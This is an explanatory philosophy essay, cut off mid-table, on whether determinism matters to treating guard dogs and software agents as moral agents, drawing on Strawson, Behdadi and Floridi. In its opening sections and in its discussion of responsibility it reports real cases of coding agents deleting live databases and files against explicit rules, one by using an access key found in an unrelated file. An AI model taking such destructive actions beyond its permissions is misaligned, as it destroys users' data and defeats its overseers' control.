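# Does determinism matter to whether animals and machines should be treated as moral agents?

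## The question and the distinctions it needs

A moral agent is a being whose conduct people can properly judge as right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether some animals and machines also qualify. Part of that disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Some hold that an animal or a machine can be a moral agent only if physical processes do not settle its choices in advance. Others leave the question of free will open, or say that it matters for blame and little else.

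Suppose a handler has taught a guard dog in a builder's yard to bark at strangers, hold them at the gate and back off on command. One afternoon a visitor with an appointment walks in. The handler calls the dog off, but it bites the visitor's arm.

Now suppose a software agent looks after a customer's files. The agent is a program built on a language model, and it can run commands as well as write text. Its instructions forbid it to delete anything without asking. While tidying a test folder, it runs into an error, treats some live files as spare copies and deletes them. When the customer asks what happened, it outputs an apology that quotes the rule it broke.

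The software case follows real events closely. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent took nine seconds in April 2026 to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The agent had been working in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to issue the deletion. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Nolan (2025) described another agent that reportedly wiped a live database during a freeze on code changes, and in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* a developer alleges that an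 agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

If physicists showed that the past and the laws of nature had made both the bite and the deletion inevitable, the visitor would still need stitches, the customer would still want the files back, and both would want to know that it won't happen again. The same would be true if physicists showed that the past and the laws had left open until the last instant whether the dog would bite. The dispute is about whether either discovery would matter to other questions: whether the dog or the program did wrong, whether anger at it makes sense, and whether it could deserve to suffer for what it did.

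### What determinism is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* starts by loosely defining a world as deterministic if, once things stand a certain way at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. More precisely, determinism holds if the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time together logically entail its complete state at every later time. If determinism holds, two possible histories that obey the same laws and match exactly at one moment also match at every later moment. If indeterminism holds, at least one such pair later differs, so at least one event could have gone otherwise given the same past and the same laws.

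Indeterminism requires only that "at least one" event be undetermined. A world could be strictly deterministic except that once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light years in radius, a few particles pop into existence for no reason. Determinism would be false in that world, but its inhabitants' choices would be, for practical purposes, as settled as they would be without the exception. So showing that the dog's bite was open would take evidence about the dog, not just proof that indeterminism is true somewhere.

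The definition covers the whole world, even though the visitor only cares about one yard, partly because influences arrive from outside. If light from Sirius catches a woman's eye tonight and she lingers outdoors to look at it, a complete description of the solar system a month ago would not have fixed what she did, because the light had not yet reached the solar system. Another reason bears more directly on agency. The immediate causes of the bite (an unfamiliar smell, a raised arm, a sore paw) look much like the dog's own grounds for biting. But the dog had no control over the state of the world in 1900 or the laws of nature, and if these together fixed the bite, it is hard to see in what sense the bite was up to the dog.

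It is just as hard to see how anything was up to the handler. If determinism is true, it applies to everyone in the story, including the visitor and the engineers who built the software agent. So anyone who says that the dog is not a moral agent *because* physics determined the bite must also say either that humans are not moral agents or that human choices escape determination in some way that a dog's do not.

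Physics has not settled whether the world is deterministic. In quantum mechanics, the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only a probability that it will decay within a given time, and many physicists take that as proof of indeterminism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, however, that the theory's basic equation is normally taken to be deterministic, and that chance enters only through an added assumption about what happens during measurement. In 1952 David Bohm produced a deterministic theory that matches the predictions of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics, although nobody has yet developed it into a replacement for the field theories of modern particle physics.

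### Three things that determinism is not

A determined event need not be predictable, though people often treat the two ideas as the same. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged this confusion in the early nineteenth century when he described determinism in terms of an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and to which "nothing would be uncertain". Real predictors know far less. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle, strict laws govern the ball, yet the slightest difference in the direction of the first shot grows with each bounce off the obstacle, until two nearly identical shots follow wildly different paths. Parts of an indeterministic world could also be highly predictable. So when a handler says he knew the dog would bite sooner or later, or a customer protests that nobody could have seen the deletion coming, they are talking about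 predictability, not determinism.

Determinism also differs from compulsion. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that a person is unfree when chained, locked up or forced at gunpoint to do what he would otherwise not do. The dog would be similarly compelled if its handler dragged it to the visitor and forced its jaws shut on his arm, as would the software agent if an intruder took over its account and typed the deletion command. Neither happened, and determinism does not imply that either did. A choice can be fully caused by earlier events and still cause the action. Determinism therefore also differs from fate, the idea that an event will happen no matter what anyone does. In a deterministic world, the dog's training was still one of the causes of the bite, so it made a difference. This leaves open whether freedom from compulsion is the only freedom that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia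 of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes an old difficulty for the view that it is: a brainwashed person may act exactly as he chooses, yet many would hesitate to call him free.

Being programmed is different from being determined. To program a being, in the ordinary sense, is to shape its behaviour for a purpose. An engineer could connect a program to a device that counts radioactive decays, and if those decays are truly random, then what the program does is random too. In a deterministic world without designers, physics would fix everything that rivers and wolves do, but no one would have programmed them. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, found that writers who deny free will to machines seldom engage with the debate over determinism. They ask instead whether a machine can be the *origin* of its actions, which philosophers call sourcehood,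 given that someone else built it. The guard dog makes it harder to separate animals from machines on this basis, because breeders and a handler shaped the dog for a purpose too.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent, in a broad sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Behdadi and Munthe describe two views of what more a moral agent needs that have dominated the debate about machines. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, holds that it must have its own beliefs, desires and other attitudes, which together give it a reason to act and directly cause what its body does. A dog that wants a stranger gone and believes that biting will drive him away arguably meets that condition. A computer, in Johnson's view, does not, because it has no mental states. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a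 moral agent interact with its environment, be able to change without an immediate external cause, and adapt the way it changes in light of results. They count search-and-rescue dogs and some software as moral agents. Neither account mentions determinism in its conditions, though Johnson elsewhere ties morality to a "non-deterministic" side of human behaviour.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defines a moral agent by convention, as whatever a society deems responsible for its actions. On this definition, people could in principle decide to admit certain computer systems or keep them out, and physics would have no direct bearing on the answer. Because these definitions differ so much, two people can disagree about whether the software agent is a moral agent even if they agree about everything it does. It helps to use the thin definition, a being whose conduct can be right or wrong, and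 to leave open whether such a being must also be subject to blame.

A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, because it can be treated cruelly but can't treat anyone else cruelly. Many people would say the same of the dog, and would think that a handler who beat it for the bite had wronged it. The software agent is harder to classify, since it is unclear whether anything could count as cruelty to it. Some ethical theories hold that only moral agents count morally, so on those theories whether a being is a patient depends on whether it is an agent. Behdadi and Munthe do not assume that link, and without it the two statuses need separate arguments.

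### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets aside two of them: a virtue (a responsible child) and a duty that comes with a role. The three remaining senses are relevant to the dog and the program.

The weakest kind of responsibility is causal. When a dog bites someone, its teeth cause the wound, just as a falling roof tile might. Causing harm does not by itself make anyone morally responsible for it. A person who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may be blameless.

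To hold someone responsible in the forward-looking sense is to make them answerable in order to protect others, correct the behaviour or repair a relationship, with no claim about what they deserve. Schlick thought responsibility was nothing more than this. He took the question of who is responsible to be the question of whom we would have to punish or reward for the punishment or reward to work. The dog may well be responsible in this sense if correction changes how it behaves at the gate, and so may the software agent if new instructions or further training change what it deletes. Critics reply that we blame people for wrongs they have already done, and that an account based only on good effects could justify blaming a handler known to be innocent if that made other handlers more careful.

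The third sense of responsibility is what philosophers call basic desert. A being is responsible in this sense if it deserves blame or praise simply for what it did, apart from any good that blaming or praising does. The worry about determinism is strongest here. If the state of the world in 1900 had already fixed that the dog would bite, correcting the dog could still work, but it is harder to see how the dog could deserve to suffer for the bite.

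The PocketOS episode shows how much these senses can differ. The agent's command caused the loss, but the forward-looking effort focused on Railway, the hosting company whose system accepted the deletion without asking a human to confirm it. Chandler recounts that the firm's founder aimed most of his criticism at Railway, and that Railway changed that part of the system so that deletions take effect only after a delay. As for desert, the agent produced text that reads like a confession, but Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The apparent confession is therefore weak evidence that the agent could deserve blame.

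### Four kinds of treatment

Somebody who asks whether to treat a being as a moral agent could have any of four things in mind.

| Kind of treatment | The guard dog | The software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting it | A ban on beating or starving it | Limits on what people may do to it, if anything can harm it |
| Giving it reasons and rules | Spoken commands | Written instructions, with explanations |
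| Correcting or restraining it | Retraining, a muzzle, a locked gate | New instructions, further training, fewer permissions |
| Blaming or punishing it | Resentment, or a penalty meant as its due | Resentment, or a penalty meant as its due |

Protection, blame and restraint do not always go together in ordinary life. A newborn gets as much protection as anyone and no blame. Restraint does not require an agent, since people build walls against rivers. In English law, a court can order the destruction of a dog that is dangerously out of control, but the human is the one fined or imprisoned (for up to five years, if an owner lets a dog injure someone). The dog receives the most drastic restraint, though nobody in the courtroom has to think it deserved this. With software, restraint may leave the agent unchanged. Chandler describes a developer, Alexey Grigorev, who lost a database to a coding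 agent in March 2026 and responded with measures that did not alter the agent: extra backups, daily tests of those backups and a lock against deletion.

So an answer about one kind of treatment need not apply to the others. Someone could decide that determinism rules out deserved punishment for the dog and still think that beating it is wrong, that training it is worthwhile and that the gate should stay locked. Someone else could decide that the software agent handles reasons well enough to count as a moral agent and still doubt that switching it off harms anybody. Behdadi and Munthe go further and propose, at least for machines, replacing the question of what makes something a moral agent with the question of how far, and in what way, to include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible.

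### The main positions

The positions differ over which of these kinds of treatment, if any, wait on the truth about determinism.

- P. F. Strawson, in an essay of 1962, held that resentment, gratitude and blame respond to the good or ill will that others show, and that people neither can nor need give them up if determinism turns out to be true.
- Mark Rowlands holds that an animal can act for moral reasons, and so be what he calls a moral subject, without being responsible for what it does.
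- Compatibilists hold that free will and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, because what counts is how an action comes out of the agent's own reasons and choices.
- Libertarians, who have no connection here with the political doctrine, hold that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world and that some beings nevertheless have it, since the past leaves more than one future open to them.
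- Free-will sceptics hold that no one, human, animal or machine, has the free will that deserving blame would require, though many of them keep responsibility in its forward-looking sense.

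## The view that moral practice does not wait on the free will debate

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy, Strawson (1962) argued that people can go on blaming, thanking and forgiving one another without first finding out whether determinism is true. He admitted that he did not know exactly what the thesis of determinism was. Emilsson (2024), in *Minimal Optimism*, uses the name "Strawson's Promise" for the hope the lecture raised, that philosophers could move past the old debate about free will because determinism is irrelevant to whether we are responsible beings. Strawson was writing about humans, and only some parts of his argument carry over to a guard dog or a software agent.

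### What people react to

Strawson began with a quarrel between an optimist and a pessimist about determinism. The optimist thinks blame and punishment are justified because they steer behaviour in ways society wants, which they would do even if determinism were true. Schlick was an optimist in this sense. The pessimist answers that just punishment requires guilt, guilt requires responsibility, responsibility requires freedom, and freedom requires determinism to be false. Strawson agreed with the pessimist that the optimist had left something out. A builder who is furious with an apprentice for leaving the gate open isn't merely trying to change the apprentice's behaviour. But Strawson thought ordinary facts about human feeling could supply what was missing without any metaphysics.

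If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt far more. Strawson's "reactive attitudes" include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in their actions, and they rest on a demand that others show us some regard. People also make this demand on behalf of strangers, and feel indignation when someone fails to meet it. They make it of themselves too, and feel guilt when they fall short.

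People may stop resenting an injury for two different reasons. One is an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed." If a man treads on someone's hand because he was pushed, others can still demand regard from him, but the injury didn't show a lack of it. The other is an exemption, such as "he's only a child" or the plea that he lives in a world of delusion. In that case the demand for regard doesn't apply to him, or applies only in part.

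People make both kinds of plea for dogs and software. If the visitor had stepped on the guard dog's paw, someone might offer that as an excuse for the bite, whereas "it's only a dog" is an exemption. Similarly, "it took the live files for spare copies" excuses the software agent, and "it's only a program" exempts it. Anyone who offers an excuse is treating the dog or the program as a candidate for resentment, at least for the moment.

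Exempting someone brings on what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means seeing the person as something to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote of someone seen wholly in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". People can also see normal adults this way out of curiosity, for reasons of policy or to relieve the strain of being involved with them, but they can't keep it up for long.

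### Why determinism is supposed to make no difference

Determinism would not excuse everyone. It does not imply that nobody ever knows what they are doing, or that every injury is an accident. Strawson pointed out that a world in which every injury had a good excuse would be a world of universal goodwill, which determinism does not guarantee.

Strawson argued that determinism couldn't exempt everyone either. People exempt small children and deluded adults because immaturity or abnormality shuts them out of ordinary adult relationships, and no coherent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi stresses that Strawson twice accused his opponent of a contradiction, which the usual readings of him don't lead readers to expect. The accusation looks weak as it stands. If a disease blinded everyone in a town, blindness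 would be normal there, but still nobody could see. An incompatibilist can likewise say that determinism would leave everyone without an ability that responsibility requires, even if lacking it were normal.

Strawson conceded that this dismissal was too easy, because it left open whether determinism should lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, all the time. He replied that people couldn't do this, because their involvement with others is too deeply rooted for a theoretical conviction to dislodge. He later wrote that the reactive attitudes are "naturally secured against arguments" that they are unjustified, in a passage that McKenna and Russell quote at the start of their introduction to essays on his work.

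Strawson also answered the objection that this is only a point about psychology, and that the real question is what it would be rational to do if determinism were true. He argued that the whole framework of attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compared it to the habit of drawing general conclusions from past experience, which nobody chose and nobody could give up. Even if someone could choose whether to keep the framework, he thought, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain and lose, not on whether determinism is true.

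Strawson's remarks about children matter most for animals and machines. Parents partly manage a toddler and partly reason with it, and they do more reasoning and less managing as the child grows. Strawson found it grotesque to think that the child's behaviour stops being determined, patch by patch, along the way. If determinism is true, it is as true of the parent as of the toddler. So when parents begin to hold a child to account, they are responding to some change in the child other than an escape from determinism.

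### A gap in the argument

Strawson later gave up part of this. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, describes a neglected exchange of 1995 in which the philosopher Rajendra Prasad laid out one of the arguments from the lecture roughly like this:

1. If an excuse or an exemption applies, resentment is inappropriate.
2. Determinism does not imply that an excuse or an exemption applies.
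3. Therefore determinism does not make resentment inappropriate.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Rain makes a road wet, but a burst pipe can do so without any rain. Determinism might likewise make resentment inappropriate on its own. The argument would be valid if it added that *only* excuses and exemptions can make resentment inappropriate, but it would then assume what it was meant to prove. Strawson accepted the criticism completely and agreed that his argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

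John Martin Fischer attacked the second premise instead. Strawson himself listed "He couldn't help it" as an excuse, and an incompatibilist will say that determinism makes it true of everybody.

De Mesel recounts that Strawson, in his reply to Prasad, said directly what acting freely requires. The agent must be free of overwhelming compulsion, have the resources and opportunity to do something else, know what he is doing, be aware of alternatives, and choose in the light of his own beliefs, attitudes and preferences. Strawson found nothing in that list that determinism would rule out, and said he was content if this made him a "mere compatibilist". This considerably weakens his promise of a way around the free will debate, because he ended up taking a side in it.

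De Mesel thinks the original lecture still explains why those conditions are the ones that count, which an ordinary compatibilist list does not. On this reading, people have a concept of responsibility at all because they care so much about the quality of one another's will. Compulsion and ignorance matter because they affect whether an act shows ill will, and determinism doesn't affect that. A man who treads on someone's hand out of contempt is still contemptuous even if his contempt has causes going back to 1900. Critics would have to show that determinism abolishes contempt, which is much harder than showing that it abolishes some kind of freedom.

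This seems right about resentment, insofar as resentment is only a response to contempt, but it is less convincing about basic desert. A sceptic can agree that the contempt was real and that resenting it is natural, yet deny that the man deserves to suffer for it. De Mesel allows that critics may object here by denying the link between the quality of someone's will and some senses of responsibility.

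### From people to dogs and programs

Strawson's point about children also applies to the guard dog. Determinism can't explain why "it's only a dog" is a good reason not to resent the bite, so anyone who counts the handler but not the dog as a moral agent needs to point to some other difference between them.

The people Strawson exempted include those whose picture of reality is pure fantasy and those with no moral sense, meaning that they are incapable of guilt or remorse. A dog may well be incapable of remorse. The software agent may have no attitude towards the customer. If so, the deletion showed neither ill will nor indifference in the sense that people resent, and the apology didn't express guilt. Setting the free will debate aside removes one reason for excluding the dog and the agent from the practice, but either could remain outside it even if Strawson was right about determinism.

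His claim that people can't give up the reactive attitudes applies much less well to software. He was talking about attitudes between people, and he doubted that anything recognisable as human society would remain without them. Society doesn't depend on resentment of software in that way. People do feel such resentment, or something close to it, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites experiments in which participants attributed wrongness and blame to AI systems. But a customer who shouts at a program in the morning can treat it as a faulty tool by lunchtime without harming her relationships with other people.

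So people do seem to have something like the choice about machines that Strawson thought nobody had about human beings. He said one ought to make such a choice by weighing the gains and losses to human life. If that is the right method, whether to treat the software agent as a moral agent depends on what would happen if people included it in their practices of blame and praise, or kept it out. The case of dogs is less clear, since people and dogs have lived together for thousands of years and many owners routinely scold and praise their dogs.

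### Rules among dogs

Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* (2021), argues that dogs also have a responsibility practice with each other, and that this makes them moral agents. Behdadi looks at whether an individual takes part in a practice whose members pick up norms, react when someone breaks them and respond to one another's reactions. Philosophers who take this approach to humans often compare blame to a conversation in which one person protests and the other explains, apologises or disputes the charge. Most writers on animals look instead for capacities inside the individual, such as the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

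The evidence comes from research on play in dogs, wolves and coyotes. A dog that wants to play makes a "play bow", crouching on its forelegs with its hindquarters in the air. If the other dog is looking away, the first dog barks, paws or bumps it to get its attention before bowing. Dogs bow more often when play gets rough, or when a bite or growl might look like real aggression. Stronger dogs hold back their bites, and a dog may roll over and take the weaker role, which would be dangerous if it couldn't rely on its partner to follow the rules.

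Behdadi's case depends more on how dogs respond when one of them breaks the rules. A dog bitten during play may stop, cock its head and squint, and the biter often bows again before play resumes. Other dogs avoid or chase off those that cheat, for instance by inviting play and then attacking. Adults are gentler with youngsters that make mistakes. After a fight, the opponents may approach each other peacefully, and a third dog may make friendly contact with the victim. Behdadi sees these behaviours as possible counterparts of protest, excuse, blame, exemption, reconciliation and consolation. Behdadi also argues from function. Humans and social canids both live in groups that need to keep the peace, and Behdadi argues that both do so through similar dispositions to learn norms, become motivated by them and communicate about breaches.

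Dogs might keep to the rules of play only because they have learned that breaking them is unpleasant. Researchers often say the same about the dog that looks guilty beside a chewed newspaper. Behdadi accepts that puppies may start following the rules for this reason, but notes that play seldom turns into a real fight, even between dogs of very different sizes. A large dog has little to fear from a small one, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation of its restraint.

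That is a fair point against fear as the explanation, but other simple motives remain possible. A large dog that enjoys the game has a reason to hold back, because a hurt partner will stop playing. A bow after a hard bite would help keep the game going whether or not it was an apology. Marc Bekoff, the ethologist whose observations Behdadi relies on, reports that a dog called Jethro bit his partner Zeke too hard, bowed and was "apologizing and asking for forgiveness". This description already interprets the bow as an apology. The third dog's friendly contact with the victim is harder to explain in this way, since the third dog has no game to rescue, but a wish to calm a tense group might be enough.

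Another objection is that dogs don't ask for or give reasons. Behdadi replies that humans often don't use words for this either. Someone shoved in a cafeteria queue says "ouch" and glares, and the person behind raises open hands with a look of surprise. The first person is demanding an explanation, and the second is giving an excuse. It's a good example, but both people could explain themselves in words if the gestures failed, and Jethro could not. Whether that matters depends on whether blame needs reasons that someone could state, or only a response that the other party can recognise.

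The objection most closely related to determinism is that dogs do not act freely or knowingly, so they cannot deserve blame for anything they do. Behdadi points out that much human moral judgement is automatic too, and that the reasons people give afterwards often differ from what moved them. Enforcing norms among dogs might also be justified by its results, if it makes young dogs competent members of the group. Behdadi concedes that these answers may not satisfy people whose intuitions rest on traditional ideas of control and rationality. The research on play therefore supports the claim that dogs take part in moral practice, and would do so equally well if determinism were true, but it does not support the claim that a dog can deserve to suffer.

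The evidence also concerns how dogs treat other dogs, whereas the guard dog bit a human visitor. Behdadi leaves open how far canine practices include humans, or human practices should include dogs. The practices overlap somewhat, since researchers have seen dogs use reconciling behaviour towards people. But a dog that knows how hard it may bite another dog in play might have no idea what the visitor was owed. Whether the guard dog is a moral agent may not have a simple yes or no answer. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, rejects the view that moral agency begins at a threshold, which fits what Strawson noticed about children.

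### Deciding what to include machines in

The doctoral thesis *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (Behdadi, 2024) extends the practice-focused approach to AI by defining moral agency as competence to take part in responsibility practices. There is no body of research on software comparable to the long record of research on play. But software can use language, which dogs cannot. The agent that deleted the customer's files could give an explanation, an excuse and an apology on request, which would make it more competent than any dog if competence required nothing else.

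Behdadi and Munthe prefer to ask how far to include machines in such practices because they have two complaints about the older debate. Its participants use so many different concepts of moral agency that they often aren't disagreeing, and their conclusions give little guidance to anyone deciding what to do with an actual machine. Suppose one philosopher thinks moral agency requires consciousness and another thinks the right behaviour is enough. Since nobody can observe consciousness directly in other people either, the first philosopher could still agree to treat a machine *as if* it were conscious when it behaves in the ways that normally count as signs of consciousness. Their dispute would then make no difference to how they treat the machine. Behdadi and Munthe add that, when in doubt, it is better to include too much than too little.

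In their view, the decision should depend on how valuable the machine's task is, what harm it might do to others, and how closer involvement with it would change human relationships. They discuss John Sullins's suggestion that people could treat machines rather like working dogs, with responsibility suited to what they have been bred and trained to do. They find a growing child a better comparison for machines that keep learning and move far from their original design. Sven Nyholm has proposed that people and machines that work together should share agency and responsibility.

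A firm could include the software agent in moral practice one part at a time. It might require the agent to give reasons before it deletes anything, challenge those reasons, record errors under the agent's name and give it more permissions as its record improves. None of this involves making the agent suffer. The firm would also have to watch how this affected everyone else. If blaming the agent becomes convenient, the engineers who gave it access to the live files may get less blame than they deserve. If nobody blames the agent, and nobody could have predicted what it did, there may be no one to blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

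In Behdadi and Munthe's proposal, free will is one ethical consideration among others rather than a requirement for every kind of treatment. It matters a lot for some kinds of treatment and hardly at all for the rest. For example, one of the practices in question is punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, and it would be odd to decide whether to include a machine in that practice without asking whether it could deserve anything.

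Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, both philosophers of technology, move still further from lists of conditions. In their relational approach, a robot's moral standing develops through how people encounter it and live with it, without their first having to establish what it has inside. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics starts from being face to face with another person, before knowing what that person is like. Gunkel extends this idea to robots and AI, as other writers had already done for animals. He also rejects the habit in Western law and philosophy of sorting everything into persons and things.

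Much of this work is about whether robots can be wronged, so it bears on moral patients more than on moral agents. Coeckelbergh, who has also written about agency, allows that people might hold a machine responsible because this serves a social purpose, whether or not the machine is a moral agent in the traditional sense. *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency* (2023) offers a compromise that covers humans, animals and machines, in which moral relationships include the facts about what an entity is like but also go beyond them.

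Some compromise between the relational view and the view based on inner properties seems necessary. A family can grow fond of a toy robot and feel nothing for the pigs they eat, but the pigs can still suffer. Relationalists can answer that those who start from inner properties have often chosen ones that flattered themselves. That is a good reason to be suspicious of any particular list of properties, but it doesn't show that what goes on inside the pig is irrelevant. Determinism plays no part in the relational approach to either animals or machines, since people encounter a dog or a robot in the same way whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic.

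### When the practice itself is at fault

A slaveholder who resented a slave's "insolence" had a genuine reactive attitude of the kind Strawson describes. He demanded regard, thought the slave had flouted that demand, and reacted with resentment. If existing practice needs no outside justification, we can fairly ask what was wrong with his resentment. *Who is responsible* (2025) discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's criticism that such attitudes often follow imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups subordinate instead of responding to anything moral.

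Excluding people from moral practices can also wrong them. Behdadi's *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* discusses Jeanette Kennett's argument that exempting mentally ill people from responsibility makes them psychologically invisible and further undermines their sense of themselves as agents. Hanna Pickard recommends that clinicians hold some patients responsible without the hurtful side of blame. These are criticisms of Strawson's own examples, since he thought the objective attitude was the only civilised one to take towards a deranged person.

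Strawson thought that moral practices could be criticised. He saw within the general framework "endless room for modification, redirection, criticism, and justification", and described the reactive attitudes as prone to self-deception and unconscious sadism. But he ruled out judging the whole framework at once. An opponent of slavery could work within it, by asking why a slaveholder who demanded regard for himself didn't owe the same regard to the people he owned. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as partly consequentialist, so that the effects of the practice help to justify it. Manuel Vargas likewise defends blame and praise because they can make people more responsive to moral considerations. When they have the opposite effect, that is a reason to reform them.

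These replies work well for humans who can join the argument, but a dog can't ask why its handler owes it less regard than he owes the visitor. Behdadi suggests separating two roles in a moral exchange: the addressee, whom others can call to account, and the addressor, who makes claims on others. Someone who takes Strawson's objective attitude toward a being denies it both roles, but a being might have only one. Behdadi argues that people should see every moral patient as an addressor, because those who see a creature merely as an object of concern are liable to miss morally important facts about it. If the handler beats the guard dog and it yelps and cowers, he should take that as a protest addressed to him, even if nobody can sensibly call the dog to account for the bite.

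This gives the dog a place in the practice without exposing it to punishment. But it rests on a psychological claim about what people notice when they take up one stance or the other, and a kind, observant keeper who never thinks of a yelp as a claim would be a counterexample. It also settles little about the software agent. Behdadi's argument covers moral patients, so it gives no reason to see the agent as an addressor unless someone first shows that the agent can be wronged.

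### Drawing the line

Behdadi and Munthe raise what they call the demarcation problem against their own proposal. If a rule about whom to include is strict enough to keep machines out, it may also exclude some humans who ought to be included. Loosening the rule to include all of those humans may also let in machines that there is no such ethical reason to include.

A rule that participants must be able to give reasons in words would exclude Jethro and Zeke, along with some people with severe disabilities who now take part in the give and take of family life. It would include the software agent, which can readily produce reasons. A rule that participants must be able to feel remorse might exclude the software agent, but it would also exclude some competent human criminals who cannot feel it, and many people would think those criminals especially should not escape blame.

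Behdadi and Munthe say they are unsure how serious the problem is. They allow that there might be sound ethical grounds for no longer counting some humans as moral agents. That sounds alarming mainly on theories that protect only moral agents. On any other theory, people can keep all their protections even if others stop blaming them.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of treatment also helps, because some mistakes are far less serious than others. Wrongly asking a program for its reasons wastes a little time, but it is cruel to make a being suffer as punishment it does not deserve. Someone still has to decide who counts as a participant when blame is at stake.

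## The view that a being can act morally without being responsible

Some philosophers hold that animals and machines can act rightly or wrongly even though they are never responsible for what they do. Parents may see a three-year-old who bites his sister in a similar way. They tell him that biting is wrong, but they do not think he deserves to suffer for it, and they may not think he is responsible for it at all. On this view, people can judge a guard dog's bite without first deciding whether the dog could deserve blame.

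The view is a reply to an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A being can act rightly or wrongly only if it can be responsible for what it does.
2. A being can be responsible for what it does only if it has free will.
3. Therefore a being without free will cannot act rightly or wrongly.

Most of the debate about determinism concerns the second premise and what free will would require. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, writing mainly about machines, and Mark Rowlands, writing about animals, reject the first premise instead, so they do not need to settle the second. In their view, if determinism rules out free will, it may rule out responsibility too, but conduct can still be right or wrong. Floridi and Sanders call a being that does good or harm without being responsible for it a moral agent, whereas Rowlands keeps "moral agent" for responsible beings and calls the others moral subjects.

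### Levels of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which someone describes it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are variables that each stand for some feature of the thing and can take certain values. For example, a collector might mention a car's single previous owner and its alarm, a mechanic might mention its replacement engine, and an economist might mention the price of its spare parts. They are describing the same car at different levels, and none of them contradicts the others. Still, some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

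At a given level, a thing's state is the set of values its observables have at one moment. Floridi and Sanders call a change of state non-deterministic if the same starting state can lead to more than one next state. Usually this means only that the description leaves something out, not that the thing itself is indeterministic. For example, if a description of a car in a garage omits the driver, it leaves open whether the car is in use, since the driver might be sitting in it listening to the radio.

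Floridi and Sanders apply their three tests for an agent at a chosen level of abstraction: interactivity, autonomy (changing state without an outside prompt) and adaptability (using experience to revise the rules for changing state).

They illustrate this with Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator duplicates them, and after a win, quadruples them. Losing moves gradually disappear from the boxes, until Menace never loses.

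Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves that the position on the board does not dictate, but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who also looks inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders think that most users of modern software are like the tournament spectator, because companies hide the code from them.

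Floridi and Sanders call any agent a moral agent if it can do something that causes moral good or evil. They imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both take in information about a patient, adjust the treatment without waiting for orders and revise their methods based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the video doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if a viewer would call both carers moral agents, then machines can be moral agents. The viewer could object that he had assumed both carers had minds. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody observes minds directly, and that what a carer meant to do matters only later, when people ask whether it was responsible.

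### A worked example

Floridi and Sanders define good and evil agents using a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a given moment and returns another value. People agree on a limit for that value, called the tolerance. An agent is good if it always stays within the tolerance and evil if any of its actions breaches it. One of their examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

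For example, suppose a dosing pump gives patients a sedative. It measures the concentration *c* of the drug in the blood, revises its plans between readings, and changes its dosing rule as it learns how patients respond, so it has all three properties of an agent. The doctors want a concentration of 10 units and will accept an error of up to 3. The threshold function is therefore the size of the difference between *c* and 10, and the tolerance is 3.

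| Reading | Concentration *c* | Distance from 10 | Within the tolerance of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Second | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Third | 14 | 4 | No |

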